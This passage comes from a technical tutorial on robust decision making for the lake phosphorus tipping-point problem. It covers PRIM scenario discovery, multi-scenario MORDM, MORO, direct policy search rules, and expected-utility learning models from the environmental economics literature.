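There are 11 failures in 25 runs, a density of 44 percent. With so few runs, each cut has to remove a whole row or column of the grid, which is a much thicker slice than an analyst would use in practice. There are four possible first cuts:

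- Removing b = 0.45 loses no failures and leaves 11 in 20 runs, or 55 percent.
- Removing the inflow of 0.010 loses one failure and leaves 50 percent.
- Removing the inflow of 0.030 loses three and leaves 40 percent.
- Removing b = 0.25 loses five and leaves 30 percent.

PRIM makes the first of these cuts and continues in the same way:

| Box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
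| All runs | 25 | 11 | 100% | 44% |
| b up to 0.40 | 20 | 11 | 100% | 55% |
| b up to 0.35 | 15 | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| b up to 0.30 | 10 | 9 | 82% | 90% |
| b up to 0.30, inflow at least 0.015 | 8 | 8 | 73% | 100% |

Pasting changes nothing here, because adding back either b = 0.35 or the inflow of 0.010 would lower the density of the last box.

The analyst now shows the town the whole sequence. The rule "b up to 0.35" catches every failure, but 4 of its 15 runs are false alarms. The last box has no false alarms but misses 3 of the 11 failures and needs two conditions. A town that fears losing the lake would probably choose the rule that catches every failure, and would learn that measuring b is worth some money. The stress test with nine distributions could not show this because b was 0.42 in every state.

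### Larger cases and awkward shapes

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats Bryant and Lempert's analysis on 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. With α at 10 percent, PRIM ends with a box of 45 runs that are all of interest. Its density is therefore 100 percent, but its coverage is only 51 percent, and it restricts six factors, more than most people could keep in mind. The analyst would normally go back to an earlier, larger box with fewer conditions, or run PRIM again on the failures outside the first box. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four boxes, with two or three factors each.

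Some conditions in a box may also be due to chance in the sample. *REDS* (2019), a paper on modified scenario discovery, describes a version of PRIM that peels on one set of runs and selects the box with the highest density on a second set.

Boxes also fit some shapes badly. In the 25 lakes, the line between failure and success runs diagonally, since a lake with a higher b can absorb more inflow. Boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they can only approximate a diagonal line in steps. One remedy, PCA-PRIM, rotates the data before peeling. Ter Horst and colleagues tested another, a decision tree that can split along slanted lines, on eight artificial shapes, and it did not outperform PRIM and CART. Slanted rules are also hard to explain, because each one uses a weighted sum of several factors. An analyst who knows the lake equation can avoid the problem by combining b and the inflows into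 a single factor, the gap between the total inflow and the largest safe inflow.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can fit a slanted boundary directly. The CEVE 421/521 course notes *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* list the method's familiarity and readable coefficients as strengths and its assumption of a linear boundary as its weakness. The boundary for the 25 lakes curves only slightly, so logistic regression would probably work well there.

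### Sensitivity analysis

Scenario discovery locates failures, whereas sensitivity analysis ranks the factors by their influence on the result. A common measure is the first-order index, the share of the variance in the result y that a factor x explains by itself:

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

For the 25 lakes, let y be 1 if the lake tips and 0 otherwise. The variance of y is 0.44 × 0.56, or 0.246. The shares of lakes that tip at the five values of b are 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, and their variance is 0.166. Dividing this by the variance of y gives an index of 0.68 for b. The same calculation gives 0.09 for the inflow. The remaining 0.23 comes from the interaction of the two, since a high inflow matters only if b is in the middle of its range.

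The index shows that b matters most, but not that lakes start to tip when b falls below about 0.35, so the analyst still needs scenario discovery or a plot to find that threshold. The index also depends on the range over which each parameter is varied. If b varied only between 0.40 and 0.45, no lake would tip, and there would be no variance to explain.

### Software

Two open-source packages cover most of these steps. Hadka, Herman and colleagues (2015) introduced OpenMORDM in *An open source framework for many-objective robust decision making* and tested it on the lake problem. One part of OpenMORDM connects a planning model to the search algorithms and to sensitivity analysis, and the other displays the results in a web browser. Analysts can extend it with R scripts. Hadka and colleagues also use it to identify factors that planners should monitor as triggers for new action. In the lake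 example, that factor would be b.

The Exploratory Modeling Workbench, or EMA Workbench, does similar work in Python. It can run a search, re-evaluate the results across sampled states, and apply PRIM and CART. ter Horst and colleagues call its version of PRIM the most widely used, although one of them, Kwakkel, developed the package. Bryant's older R package, sdtoolkit, also runs PRIM and tests whether a box is reproducible.

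Analysts should check ready-made lake models before using them. The one in SALib, a Python library for sensitivity analysis, draws a single natural inflow for each combination of factors and uses it every year, so the lake has no wet or dry years. It also simulates as many years as there are combinations, so sampling 1,000 combinations produces 1,000-year runs.

### Errors to look for

Testing strategies over too narrow a range of conditions can hide their weaknesses. For example, the compromise strategy looks almost perfectly robust because the test stops at an average inflow of 0.03. Too wide a range can include conditions in which the lake tips whatever the town does, which lowers every strategy's score without helping the town choose between them.

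The width of the range can change which plan ranks first. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of airport planning in which a fixed plan did better over a narrow range of future demand and an adaptive plan did better over a wide one.

For the lake problem, their own results are more reassuring. They re-evaluated 4,611 strategies on hundreds of sets of 20 to 100 states. Some sets spread the states evenly over the ranges of five uncertain factors, and others clustered them or lined them up from best to worst. The choice of set often changed a strategy's robustness by more than 10 percent but rarely changed the ranking of the strategies. How the states covered the ranges mattered more than how many there were. This supports comparing strategies by rank, but all the sets came from the same ranges, so the result is weak evidence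 of what happens when the ranges are wrong. In the nine-distribution test, adding an average inflow of 0.04 would leave the compromise ahead of the utility strategy, by about 75 percent to 50 percent.

A density of 90 percent means that nine in ten of the sampled runs in the box failed. Like the 33 percent, it is not a probability. Sampling more lakes with a low b and a high inflow would raise the density without making the lake any more likely to tip.

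Analysts often draw too few samples near the tipping threshold, where the results change. The nine distributions include 30,000 states around an inflow of 0.02 and 30,000 around 0.03, but almost none in between. A steady release of 0.02 becomes unsafe at an inflow of about 0.026, but from the 90,000 states an analyst could tell only that this point lies between 0.02 and 0.03. Eleven runs with inflows from 0.020 to 0.030 in steps of 0.001 would locate it much more precisely. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) recommends adding runs step by step in the regions where the algorithm most needs data.

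The rate of rare failures is also hard to estimate. The compromise tipped the lake in 2 of the 10,000 states from the worst distribution, but another 10,000 draws could easily give none or six.

Labels near the threshold can also be wrong, because the lake tips slowly there. With a total inflow of 0.047, just over the limit, the lake takes well over a century to pass 0.5, so it would be labeled a success in a hundred-year simulation.

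## Searching under many scenarios and letting the plan respond

The basic procedure has two weaknesses. It searches for strategies under one reference scenario and tests their robustness only afterwards, so the analyst can only choose among the strategies already found. It also fixes every release in advance, so a town keeps to its schedule even when it sees phosphorus rising faster than expected. Analysts can address the first weakness by including more scenarios in the search, and the second by replacing the schedule with a rule that sets each release from the lake's current phosphorus level.

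A scenario here means one setting of the five deeply uncertain factors (b, q, the mean and standard deviation of natural inflow, and δ). The results for each scenario are averages over many random inflow series.

### What a search under one scenario misses

Under the reference scenario, the search discards any strategy that scores slightly worse than another on every goal, even if it would do far better in a wetter lake. Because the archive keeps only one strategy per box, the search can also discard a robust schedule and keep a fragile one with nearly equal scores. The stress test cannot recover strategies that the search has discarded.

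### Repeating the search in several scenarios

Watson and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Incorporating deeply uncertain factors into the many objective search process*, extended MORDM by searching again under the conditions that defeat the first set of strategies. The extended procedure, multi-scenario MORDM, works like this:

1. The analyst searches under the reference scenario, as before.
2. The analyst stress-tests the strategies and uses scenario discovery to find the conditions in which they fail.
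3. The analyst picks a few scenarios from those conditions and runs a separate search in each.
4. The analyst pools the strategies from all the searches and stress-tests the pool.

Watson and Kasprzyk applied this to water planning in the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas. They set up several versions of the problem to show how the choice of severe scenarios changes the resulting plans.

Choosing the scenarios by hand is the weak point. Scenario discovery returns ranges, such as "b up to 0.35", and the analyst decides which value within a range to use. Eker and Kwakkel add that picking only severe cases ignores the variety of possible futures. They also say that different strategies can fail under different conditions, so the failures of one are a poor guide to the others. They selected scenarios by calculation instead.

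They drew 500 scenarios and simulated each with five randomly generated release schedules, which gave 2,500 cases. They kept only the cases in the worse half on all four goals (peak phosphorus, reliability, income and steadiness of releases), and 206 remained. From these they chose the four that differed most in their results. To measure the difference within a set of four, they calculated the distance d between each pair of cases across the four goals and combined the distances:

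D = w · (mean of d) + (1 − w) · (smallest d), with w = 0.5

The formula includes the smallest distance so that a set with two near-duplicates and two outliers can't score well. The computer checked every possible set of four, about 72 million.

*Multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization under deep uncertainty* (Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen, 2021) reuses the four scenarios and lists their values. The last column below shows the result of solving the lake equation for each scenario, assuming the same inflow every year.

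| Scenario | b | q | Mean natural inflow | Largest steady release that keeps the lake clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.420 | 2.000 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 3.049 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 2.585 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 2.969 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 2.971 | 0.033 | 0.021 |

A steady release of 0.025, close to the best for the reference lake, eventually tips all four of the other lakes. The town can still save each of them, so the extra searches can find plans that do. In a scenario where natural inflow alone tips the lake, a search could not find a way to protect it.

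When the town follows a fixed schedule, two of the filter's four conditions don't depend on how the lake behaves, so the filter is less selective than it looks. The steadiness of releases depends only on the schedule, so that condition can distinguish between the five random schedules but not between scenarios. Income depends only on the schedule and the discount factor.

Eker and Kwakkel ran one search in the reference scenario and one in each of the four other scenarios, then dropped every schedule with a reliability of 80 percent or less. That left 13 schedules from the reference search and 37 from the others, and they re-evaluated all 50 in 1,000 scenarios. The 37 offered a wider choice of trade-offs, and many were more robust than the reference schedules on every goal except peak phosphorus.

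Eker and Kwakkel then repeated the exercise with four scenarios drawn at random, which yielded 53 schedules, and found that the careful selection had mattered little. In both the selected and the random group, exactly one schedule was in the better half on all four goals when they measured robustness by the mean and spread of results, and exactly two were when they measured it by largest regret. They attribute this similarity to features of the lake model. However, they tried only one random draw, and each search ran for only 10,000 evaluations, whereas Bartholomew and Kwakkel later used 500,000 for the same kind of schedule. Stopping the searches early could have hidden a real difference between good and bad scenarios.

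### Putting robustness into the search

Multi-scenario MORDM still optimizes for one scenario at a time. Many-objective robust optimization (MORO) makes robustness itself the thing that the algorithm improves. Bartholomew and Kwakkel set it up for the lake as follows:

1. The analyst draws 50 scenarios that cover the ranges of the uncertain factors and keeps the same 50 throughout.
2. The algorithm proposes a strategy, and the computer simulates it in all 50.
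3. For each goal, the computer counts the share of the 50 scenarios in which the strategy meets a performance requirement.
4. The algorithm treats the four shares as its goals and searches for strategies that trade them off.
5. The analyst re-evaluates the final strategies in thousands of new scenarios.

A strategy that does well in the reference scenario but badly in 30 of the 50 scenarios now scores badly from the start. The search takes more computing time, because every candidate needs 50 simulations instead of the one that MORDM needs. The analyst also has to choose the robustness measure and the requirements before the search, without having seen any trade-offs. Singh and colleagues had placed that step after the search for this reason.

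The requirements in this study were a peak phosphorus level below the critical level, a reliability of 0.8, an income of 0.75 and an inertia, or steadiness of releases, of 0.99. In the lowest quarter of the discount factor's range, below 0.945, a town that released the maximum of 0.1 every year for a century would still earn less than 0.75, so no strategy can meet the income requirement in those scenarios, however the lake behaves.

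### Treating each scenario's results as separate goals

MORO reduces each goal's 50 results to one share, so the town cannot see in which scenarios a strategy does poorly. Shavazipour and colleagues instead treat each goal in each scenario as a separate objective. With four goals and five scenarios (the reference and Eker and Kwakkel's four), they optimize 20 objectives at once and look for schedules that no other schedule dominates across all 20.

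Evolutionary algorithms work poorly with that many goals, so Shavazipour and colleagues turn the problem into a series of single-goal problems. The planner writes down a wish list, a target z for each goal i in each scenario p. The computer then looks for the schedule x whose results f come closest to the list:

minimize over x: max over i,p of w(i,p)·[f(i,p) − z(i,p)] + ε · Σ w(i,p)·[f(i,p) − z(i,p)]

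Every goal is written so that lower is better, and the weights w put the goals on a common scale. The first term is the largest shortfall from the wish list. The second term, with a very small ε, breaks ties in favor of schedules that do better on the remaining goals. Each of the 50 wish lists gave one schedule.

Shavazipour and colleagues stress-tested these in 1,000 scenarios, along with two earlier sets of fixed schedules, 50 from Eker and Kwakkel and 86 from a single-scenario search by Quinn, Reed and Keller. The table gives the best share that any schedule in each set reached.

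| Search | Reliability above 95% | Income above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario (Quinn and colleagues) | 63.4% of scenarios | 62.9% |
| Several scenarios, one at a time (Eker and Kwakkel) | 63.7% | 100% |
| Five scenarios together (Shavazipour and colleagues) | 76.9% | 100% |

The 76.9 percent is the highest share possible. Shavazipour and colleagues calculated the best achievable reliability in each scenario and found that in 231 of the 1,000 no schedule gets above 95 percent. A town can reach this ceiling without any search, because reliability only falls as releases rise, so a schedule that releases almost nothing passes wherever passing is possible. A steady release of about 0.036 earns more than 0.2 in every scenario even though it tips the reference lake, because the income formula leaves out the damage from murky water. The best shares in the table therefore come from the extremes,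 and they are a poor guide to the schedules in between that a town might adopt. A reliability filter had also removed the riskiest schedules from the earlier sets, while the new set had no filter.

Shavazipour and colleagues' method needed about 148,000 evaluations for all 50 schedules, against 200,000 for the single-scenario search by Quinn and colleagues, and on that basis they say it takes less computation. But each of their evaluations covers five scenarios, so the work amounts to about 740,000 single-scenario simulations. Computing time on their laptop rose accordingly, from 72 minutes with the reference scenario alone to nearly six hours with five.

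Shavazipour and colleagues also say that the method guarantees undominated schedules. This holds only if the solver finds the true optimum for each wish list. The solver they used follows local slopes, and reliability changes in steps as single years cross the critical level, so it can stop before reaching the optimum. In the runs with one scenario, only 32 to 39 of the 50 schedules were distinct and undominated, which they attribute mainly to random variation in the inflow.

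The number of scenarios in the search made less difference than they expected. Searching with 50 scenarios instead of five made the schedules more cautious, with better reliability and lower income, but hardly changed the range of robustness. They attribute this to the test case. In the lake problem, the schedule that earns most in one scenario earns most in all of them, so there is little conflict between scenarios for a search to resolve. They want new benchmark problems in which a plan that does well in one scenario does badly in another.

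### A rule in place of a schedule

All of these searches can still return a schedule that ignores the lake. Direct policy search optimizes a rule instead. The rule takes the phosphorus level X(t) that the town measures and returns that year's release. Analysts usually build it from radial basis functions, bell-shaped curves that each respond most strongly near one phosphorus level. In the form that Zatarain Salazar and colleagues use, scaled here to the largest release of 0.1, the rule is

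a(t) = 0.1 · Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−(X(t) − cᵢ)² / rᵢ²)

The center cᵢ sets where a curve peaks, the radius rᵢ sets its width, and the weight wᵢ sets how much it contributes to the total. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. By adding a few such curves, the search can produce a rule that falls steeply, falls gently or levels off.

Zatarain Salazar and colleagues' rule for the lake uses three curves and has nine parameters, eight of them free because the weights sum to 1. Singh and colleagues' schedule has twenty numbers, and a schedule with yearly releases has a hundred. The rule would still have nine parameters if the town planned for two centuries, but it would have more if the town measured more things. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues follow a guideline of using two more curves than there are measured quantities, and each curve has a center and a radius for every quantity plus one weight.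 That makes 20 parameters for two quantities and 35 for three.

The evolutionary search works as before, except that it varies the parameters of the rule. The computer applies the rule to the current phosphorus level to get each simulated release.

A rule with a single curve can show why this helps. In this example, the town sets a(t) = 0.1 · exp(−X(t)² / 0.15²), the lake starts clear, and the natural inflow is constant. The town applies the same rule in every row and doesn't know the inflow or the removal rate.

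| Natural inflow | Removal rate b | Release settles at | Largest safe steady release | Phosphorus settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.160 |
| 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.179 |
| 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.204 |
| 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.250 |
| 0.02 | 0.378 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.199 |

The release ends up close to the safe limit each time because the rule responds to the phosphorus level, which is higher in a lake that is wetter or clears more slowly. At the inflow in the fourth row, the compromise schedule would tip the lake. If the town released a constant 0.006 at that inflow, the tipping threshold would be a phosphorus level of 0.250, so one wet year could tip the lake. Under the rule, the town cuts its release as soon as the level rises, and the lake returns to 0.250.

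The rule can require cuts that few farms or factories could make so quickly. With an inflow of 0.02, the town releases 0.1 in the first year, 0.053 in the second and 0.034 in the third. Later studies include steady releases among their goals for this reason. The rule also requires the town to measure phosphorus every year and have the power to act on the result at once.

The same rule can fail if the town applies it only once every ten years. The town then keeps releasing 0.1 for the whole first decade, because the lake was clear when it made the decision. Phosphorus passes 0.5 in year 6 and reaches 1.16 by year 10. A town that can act only once a decade needs a different rule, with a much lower release when the lake is clear.

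### Evidence for rules

Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017), in *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management*, compared rules with fixed schedules on the lake problem with five deeply uncertain factors. The rules gave better and more robust trade-offs and took much less computation to find. The schedules kept reliability above 95 percent in only about 60 percent of the stress-test scenarios. In an earlier report on the same work, *Improving Multi-Objective Management of Water Quality Tipping Points*, Quinn and Reed (2015) note that a rule sets in advance which phosphorus level triggers which cut, so residents know what to watch and what will follow. Lempert and Collins (2007) had already used a different method to let a planner learn about the lake.

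Adaptive strategies also have some support from climate policy, where Marangoni et al. used direct policy search to set emission cuts and found that adaptive strategies strongly reduce high regrets. The strategies protect against spending too much if the climate proves less sensitive to greenhouse gases, and against excessive warming if it proves more sensitive.

The choice of curve seems to matter little for the town. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues tried seven curve shapes, each from ten random starts. The shape substantially affected the results for the Conowingo reservoir in the eastern United States, which serves hydropower, city water supply, a nuclear plant, fish and recreation. It had less influence on the quality of the trade-offs for the lake, although the rules looked different.

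### Nine combinations on one lake

Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested both remedies together. They paired each of three searches (MORDM, multi-scenario MORDM and MORO) with each of three kinds of plan: a fixed schedule of yearly releases, a rule that the town applies every year, and a rule that it applies every ten years. They included the ten-year rule because real authorities need time to carry out changes. Multi-scenario MORDM used the reference scenario and four others, chosen separately for each kind of plan with Eker and Kwakkel's method. Bartholomew and Kwakkel then re-evaluated every strategy in the same 10,000 scenarios and calculated the share in which it met each of the four requirements.

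They compared sets of strategies by hypervolume, the volume a set dominates in a space with four axes, one for the share of scenarios in which a strategy meets each requirement. A single strategy that met each requirement in 60 percent of scenarios would score 0.6⁴, or 0.13. They also pooled the strategies from all three searches and counted how many from each search remained undominated. The table gives the hypervolume, then how many strategies remained undominated out of the number found.

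| Kind of plan | MORDM | Multi-scenario MORDM | MORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.044 (1 of 90) | 0.064 (25 of 291) | 0.058 (7 of 7) |
| Rule every ten years | 0.010 (2 of 48) | 0.142 (26 of 113) | 0.122 (6 of 6) |
| Rule every year | 0.153 (6 of 110) | 0.216 (58 of 209) | 0.190 (22 of 22) |

Strategies from the other searches dominate almost all of those from the single-scenario search. Multi-scenario MORDM has the highest hypervolume in every row, though Bartholomew and Kwakkel warn that its much larger sets help it score well on this measure. Every MORO strategy remains in the pooled set, and they judge that these are often the better compromises, since they nearly match the best reliability while meeting the income requirement in many more scenarios. But MORO had an advantage because it optimized the same measure, with the same requirements, that the final test used.

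The kind of plan matters more than the search. The yearly rule from plain MORDM scores 0.153, more than double the best result for any fixed schedule. Bartholomew and Kwakkel write that more adaptive plans are more robust even when MORDM finds them, but the ten-year rule is an exception. Under MORDM it scores 0.010, below the fixed schedule. This may be because a rule tuned to one lake can commit the town to ten years of releases that another lake cannot absorb, as the single-curve example suggests. Multi-scenario search raises the rule's score to 0.142.

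### The price of robustness

A strategy that copes with many lakes is usually not the best for any one of them. Bartholomew and Kwakkel measured this loss by calculating the hypervolume again, this time from the ordinary scores on the four goals in a single scenario. These are the results for the reference scenario:

| Kind of plan | MORDM | Multi-scenario MORDM | MORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.053 |
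| Rule every ten years | 0.348 | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| Rule every year | 0.361 | 0.325 | 0.237 |

In the scenario MORDM uses for its search, multi-scenario MORDM achieves 5 to 13 percent less than MORDM. MORO achieves 81 percent less with fixed schedules and about 30 percent less with rules. Part of MORO's shortfall comes from the size of the sets, since seven schedules cannot cover a range of trade-offs as well as ninety.

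In the other scenarios, multi-scenario MORDM did best in 10 of 12 comparisons and MORO in two. The mean inflow printed for the scenario in one of those two is 0.0039, which is probably a misprint because it is below the range's minimum of 0.01 and equals the scenario's standard deviation. Bartholomew and Kwakkel conclude that the kind of plan has no clear influence on the price of robustness. The reference scenario alone would suggest that rules lower that price, but in the other scenarios MORO's rules often do much worse, especially those for every ten years.

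### Computing cost

Bartholomew and Kwakkel measure the computation needed for one full search in evaluations, each of which simulates one strategy in one scenario. The last column gives the time the search would take on a single processor at one second per evaluation.

| Plan and search | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, MORDM | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Rule, multi-scenario MORDM | 500,000 | 6 days |
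| Rule, MORO | 5,000,000 | 58 days |
| Fixed schedule, MORDM | 500,000 | 6 days |
| Fixed schedule, multi-scenario MORDM | 2,500,000 | 29 days |
| Fixed schedule, MORO | 15,000,000 | 174 days |

They also repeated the searches from different random starts, 50 times for MORDM, 20 for multi-scenario MORDM and 10 for MORO. The methods that needed more computation therefore had fewer chances to recover from an unlucky start. The evaluation counts exclude the stress test, and including it narrows the gap a little. Re-evaluating 291 schedules in 10,000 scenarios takes 2.9 million evaluations, more than a single full search for those schedules, while re-evaluating MORO's seven schedules takes 70,000.

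### Which version to use

Bartholomew and Kwakkel generally recommend multi-scenario MORDM. It comes close to MORO in robustness, loses little in any single scenario and needs a sixth to a tenth of the computation. They would use MORO only for a fixed plan where robustness clearly comes first. Their results support this, but come from a lake that tips under nearly the same conditions whichever strategy the town follows. Four extra scenarios can cover one kind of failure. In a system where one plan fails in droughts and another when demand grows, an analyst who chose scenarios from the first plan's failures would miss the second kind and have to repeat the selection after each round. MORO avoids this by sampling the whole range, provided the sample is large enough. Fifty scenarios were enough for the lake, but Bartholomew and Kwakkel say that other systems may need more.

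A planner should choose between a fixed schedule and a rule before starting the search. A town that can measure phosphorus and change its releases every year should search for a rule that sets each year's releases from the measurements. Searching for a rule in five scenarios takes 500,000 evaluations, the same as searching for a fixed schedule in one, and the result is far more robust. If 500,000 evaluations is too many, a rule from plain MORDM, which takes 100,000, is a better choice than any of the fixed schedules.

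When decisions are made only once a decade, as with many permits and investment plans, the analyst should not rely on a single scenario, because the search made the greatest difference there. Some decisions, such as the capacity of a dam, cannot be corrected later. The planner then needs a fixed plan, and MORO is worth the computing time if the model runs fast. If the model is slow, the analyst can use multi-scenario MORDM or try the wish lists of Shavazipour and colleagues, which produce a few schedules in the region the planner cares about without mapping the whole front.

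A planner who has a fast model, and for whom protecting the lake outweighs almost every other goal, can fully combine searching under many scenarios with letting the plan respond. EMA Workbench's *robust_optimization_lake_model_dps.py* places the rule from Quinn and colleagues inside a robust optimization and can serve as a template. Bartholomew and Kwakkel's yearly rules from MORO also combine the two approaches.

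## Expected-utility plans and robust plans compared

A town that maximizes expected utility may lose its lake even if it follows a rule that lets it correct its releases when the lake changes unexpectedly. In the 2015 lake study, the MEU strategy tipped the lake at the highest average inflow, but the town there had to fix its releases a century ahead. Economists and ecologists had already computed plans for planners who watch the lake and revise their beliefs about its threshold. Some of these planners lose the lake repeatedly, while others protect it.

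### A manager who learns and still loses the lake

Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), in *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems*, use a lake in which recycling switches on all at once, instead of rising along the smooth curve used so far:

X(t+1) = B·X(t) + n + a(t) + ε(t), plus r if X(t) is at or above the tipping threshold

B is the share of the lake's phosphorus that remains from one year to the next, n is the average natural inflow, ε(t) is the random part of the inflow, r is the recycled phosphorus, and a(t) is again the town's release. Economists who reuse the model set B = 0.1, n = 0.02 and r = 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for ε. Annual utility is 1.5·a(t) − X(t)², and the discount factor is 0.99.

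In Bond and Loomis (2008), *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, the manager does not know that the lake has a threshold and weighs two models, one in which recycling never occurs and one in which it always does. Each year the manager compares the new phosphorus level with the two forecasts and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to shift weight toward the model that came closer. The manager then picks the release with the highest expected utility under the current weights.

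Both models lead the manager to the same phosphorus level. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, show that the best plan aims for an expected level of

(k/2)·(1/δ − B) = 0.75 × (1.01 − 0.1) ≈ 0.68

where k = 1.5 is the value of a unit of release. A manager who is sure that recycling occurs releases 0.2 less than one who is sure that it doesn't, but both aim for 0.68. If the true threshold is 0.7, one of the two values that Bond and Loomis use, the arithmetic produces a cycle:

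1. While the lake is clear, the model without recycling forecasts it correctly. The two forecasts differ by 0.2, so a typical clear year multiplies the odds in favor of that model by about 2.7. Five such years turn even odds into about 150 to 1.
2. The manager raises the release until the expected level is 0.68. Random inflow now pushes phosphorus to 0.7 or higher in about 45 percent of years.
3. Once recycling starts, phosphorus averages 0.88. The manager still trusts the wrong model, and needs about as many murky years to lose confidence in it as there were clear years to gain it.
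4. The manager comes to believe that recycling always occurs and cuts the release by 0.2. Phosphorus soon falls below 0.7, recycling stops, and the level averages 0.48. The clear years then rebuild trust in the model without recycling.

Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, summarize Peterson and colleagues' result as periodic collapse and recovery under optimal management. Brozović and Schlenker object that the collapses come from the manager's beliefs, because Peterson and colleagues do not let the manager recognize that a threshold exists. Utility maximization does not require that restriction. Boettiger (2012), in *Robust control uncertainty reading notes*, similarly describes the manager's learning as a choice between two given models. Neither is true, so no amount of data can lead the manager to the true model.

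The objection is correct, but real managers can also leave a threshold out of their models, because a manager whose lake has always been clear has little reason to include one. Carpenter warns against basing decisions on a single "optimal" model and advises managers to plan with diverse families of models.

### What a clear lake reveals

The threshold is still hard to find after it is added to the list of models. In Peterson and colleagues' lake example, if the water stays clear for a year at a phosphorus level of 0.5, the manager learns only that the threshold is above 0.5. The manager can learn more only by letting phosphorus rise, which is the risk they want to avoid.

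Carpenter simulated this conflict in a draft chapter, *Can We Predict Thresholds Without Crossing Them?* (2003). His lake stores phosphorus in its sediment, and as the store grows, a smaller inflow can tip the lake. A manager measures phosphorus in the water and the sediment, refits a model every year and uses it to set the next input target. Carpenter chose assumptions that made the threshold easier to anticipate than it would be in practice. It was still very difficult to find, even with bold experiments, and the most informative experiments tipped the lake. A few simple precautionary rules prevented unwanted shifts but left the manager with less information.

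Bond and Loomis calculated how much a manager should experiment. Their manager knows that the lake's phosphorus threshold is either 0.2 or 0.7. Under passive learning, the manager updates the probability of each threshold but chooses each phosphorus release as if those probabilities would never change. Under active learning, the manager also considers the value of what a release will reveal about the threshold. At phosphorus levels between 0.2 and 0.7, a passive learner who gives the two thresholds equal probability releases less than one who is certain of either.

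Active learning brought small gains. Bond and Loomis simulated 1,000 centuries for each threshold. The active learner did better than the passive one in 89 percent of them when the threshold was 0.7, but in only 45 percent when it was 0.2. Experiments with high releases do more harm when the threshold is low. The average difference between the two learners was not significant at either threshold.

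*Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations* (Rogers, 2013) reports that planners who count the value of learning generally accept a greater risk of crossing the threshold. In Bond and Loomis's results, however, the active learner sometimes releases less than the passive one, so the direction of the effect depends on the model.

### Caution that rises and then falls

Brozović and Schlenker's own manager knows that a threshold exists. They changed the lake so that this year's random inflow can push it over the threshold at once, which let them solve for the best plan exactly. The plan aims below the level of 0.68 by an amount that they call the precautionary reduction:

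precaution = φ(z)/(2σ) · (B·k·r + 2·C·r + r²)

C is the threshold and σ is the standard deviation of the random inflow that can push the lake across it. The variable z is the distance from the planned level to the threshold, divided by σ, and φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. Solving the equation for a threshold of 0.7 gives:

| Spread σ | Precaution |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 |
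| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.07 |

If the inflow does not vary, the manager can hold the lake at 0.68 without risk of crossing the threshold. As the spread of inflows grows, keeping the lake at a lower level prevents more and more crossings but reduces income. When the spread is very large, crossing depends mostly on the weather, so a lower release reduces income and prevents few crossings.

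Uncertainty about the location of the threshold has a similar effect. Brozović and Schlenker use this effect to explain a kind of dispute in climate policy. Suppose two groups both expect the threshold to be 0.2 above the target level, but the optimists put the standard deviation of that estimate at 0.1 and the pessimists at 0.4. Research that narrows the uncertainty should then make the optimists less cautious and the pessimists more cautious.

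Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock conclude that uncertainty calls for lower phosphorus inputs, but Brozović and Schlenker find that caution can decrease when uncertainty is high. They point out that some earlier numerical results show the same pattern, which one of the earlier teams had dismissed as a computational error. Their own result depends on the manager being able to fully correct the lake the next year. They expect a stronger incentive for caution if the threshold is irreversible.

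### When a possible shift calls for precaution

Polasky and colleagues ask the question for any resource that people use up, with a fishery as their example. Without any threat, the best fish stock s satisfies G′(s) = ρ, where G(s) is the yearly growth of the stock and ρ is the interest rate. At that stock, leaving one more fish in the water earns the same return as money in the bank. They then add a yearly chance of a regime shift, a sudden and lasting change in the system.

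| | Chance is outside the planner's control | Chance rises as the stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses to zero | Fish more | Could go either way |
| The stock survives but grows more slowly | No change | Fish less |

In the top left case, the threat of collapse acts like a higher interest rate. If a stock s grows by s·(1 − s) and the interest rate is 5 percent, the best stock is 0.475. A 5 percent yearly chance of total collapse lowers it to 0.45, because fish left in the water may be lost. In the bottom left case, the planner can still sell the surplus fish after the shift, so the threat doesn't change the best stock before it. In the bottom right case, a larger stock also makes the shift less likely, which is a reason to hold more.

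Releasing phosphorus makes the lake more likely to tip. Tipping alters how the amount of phosphorus in the water changes from then on, but not the amount already there. Polasky and colleagues find that an expected-utility planner should release less in this case. They assume, however, that the planner knows the probability of a shift at every stock level, so their result does not cover deep uncertainty.

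### Lempert and Collins's lake town

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared maximum expected utility, the precautionary principle and three kinds of robustness on a single lake. *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for the university course ENGS 199.20, reconstructs their model and gives figures for two strategies.

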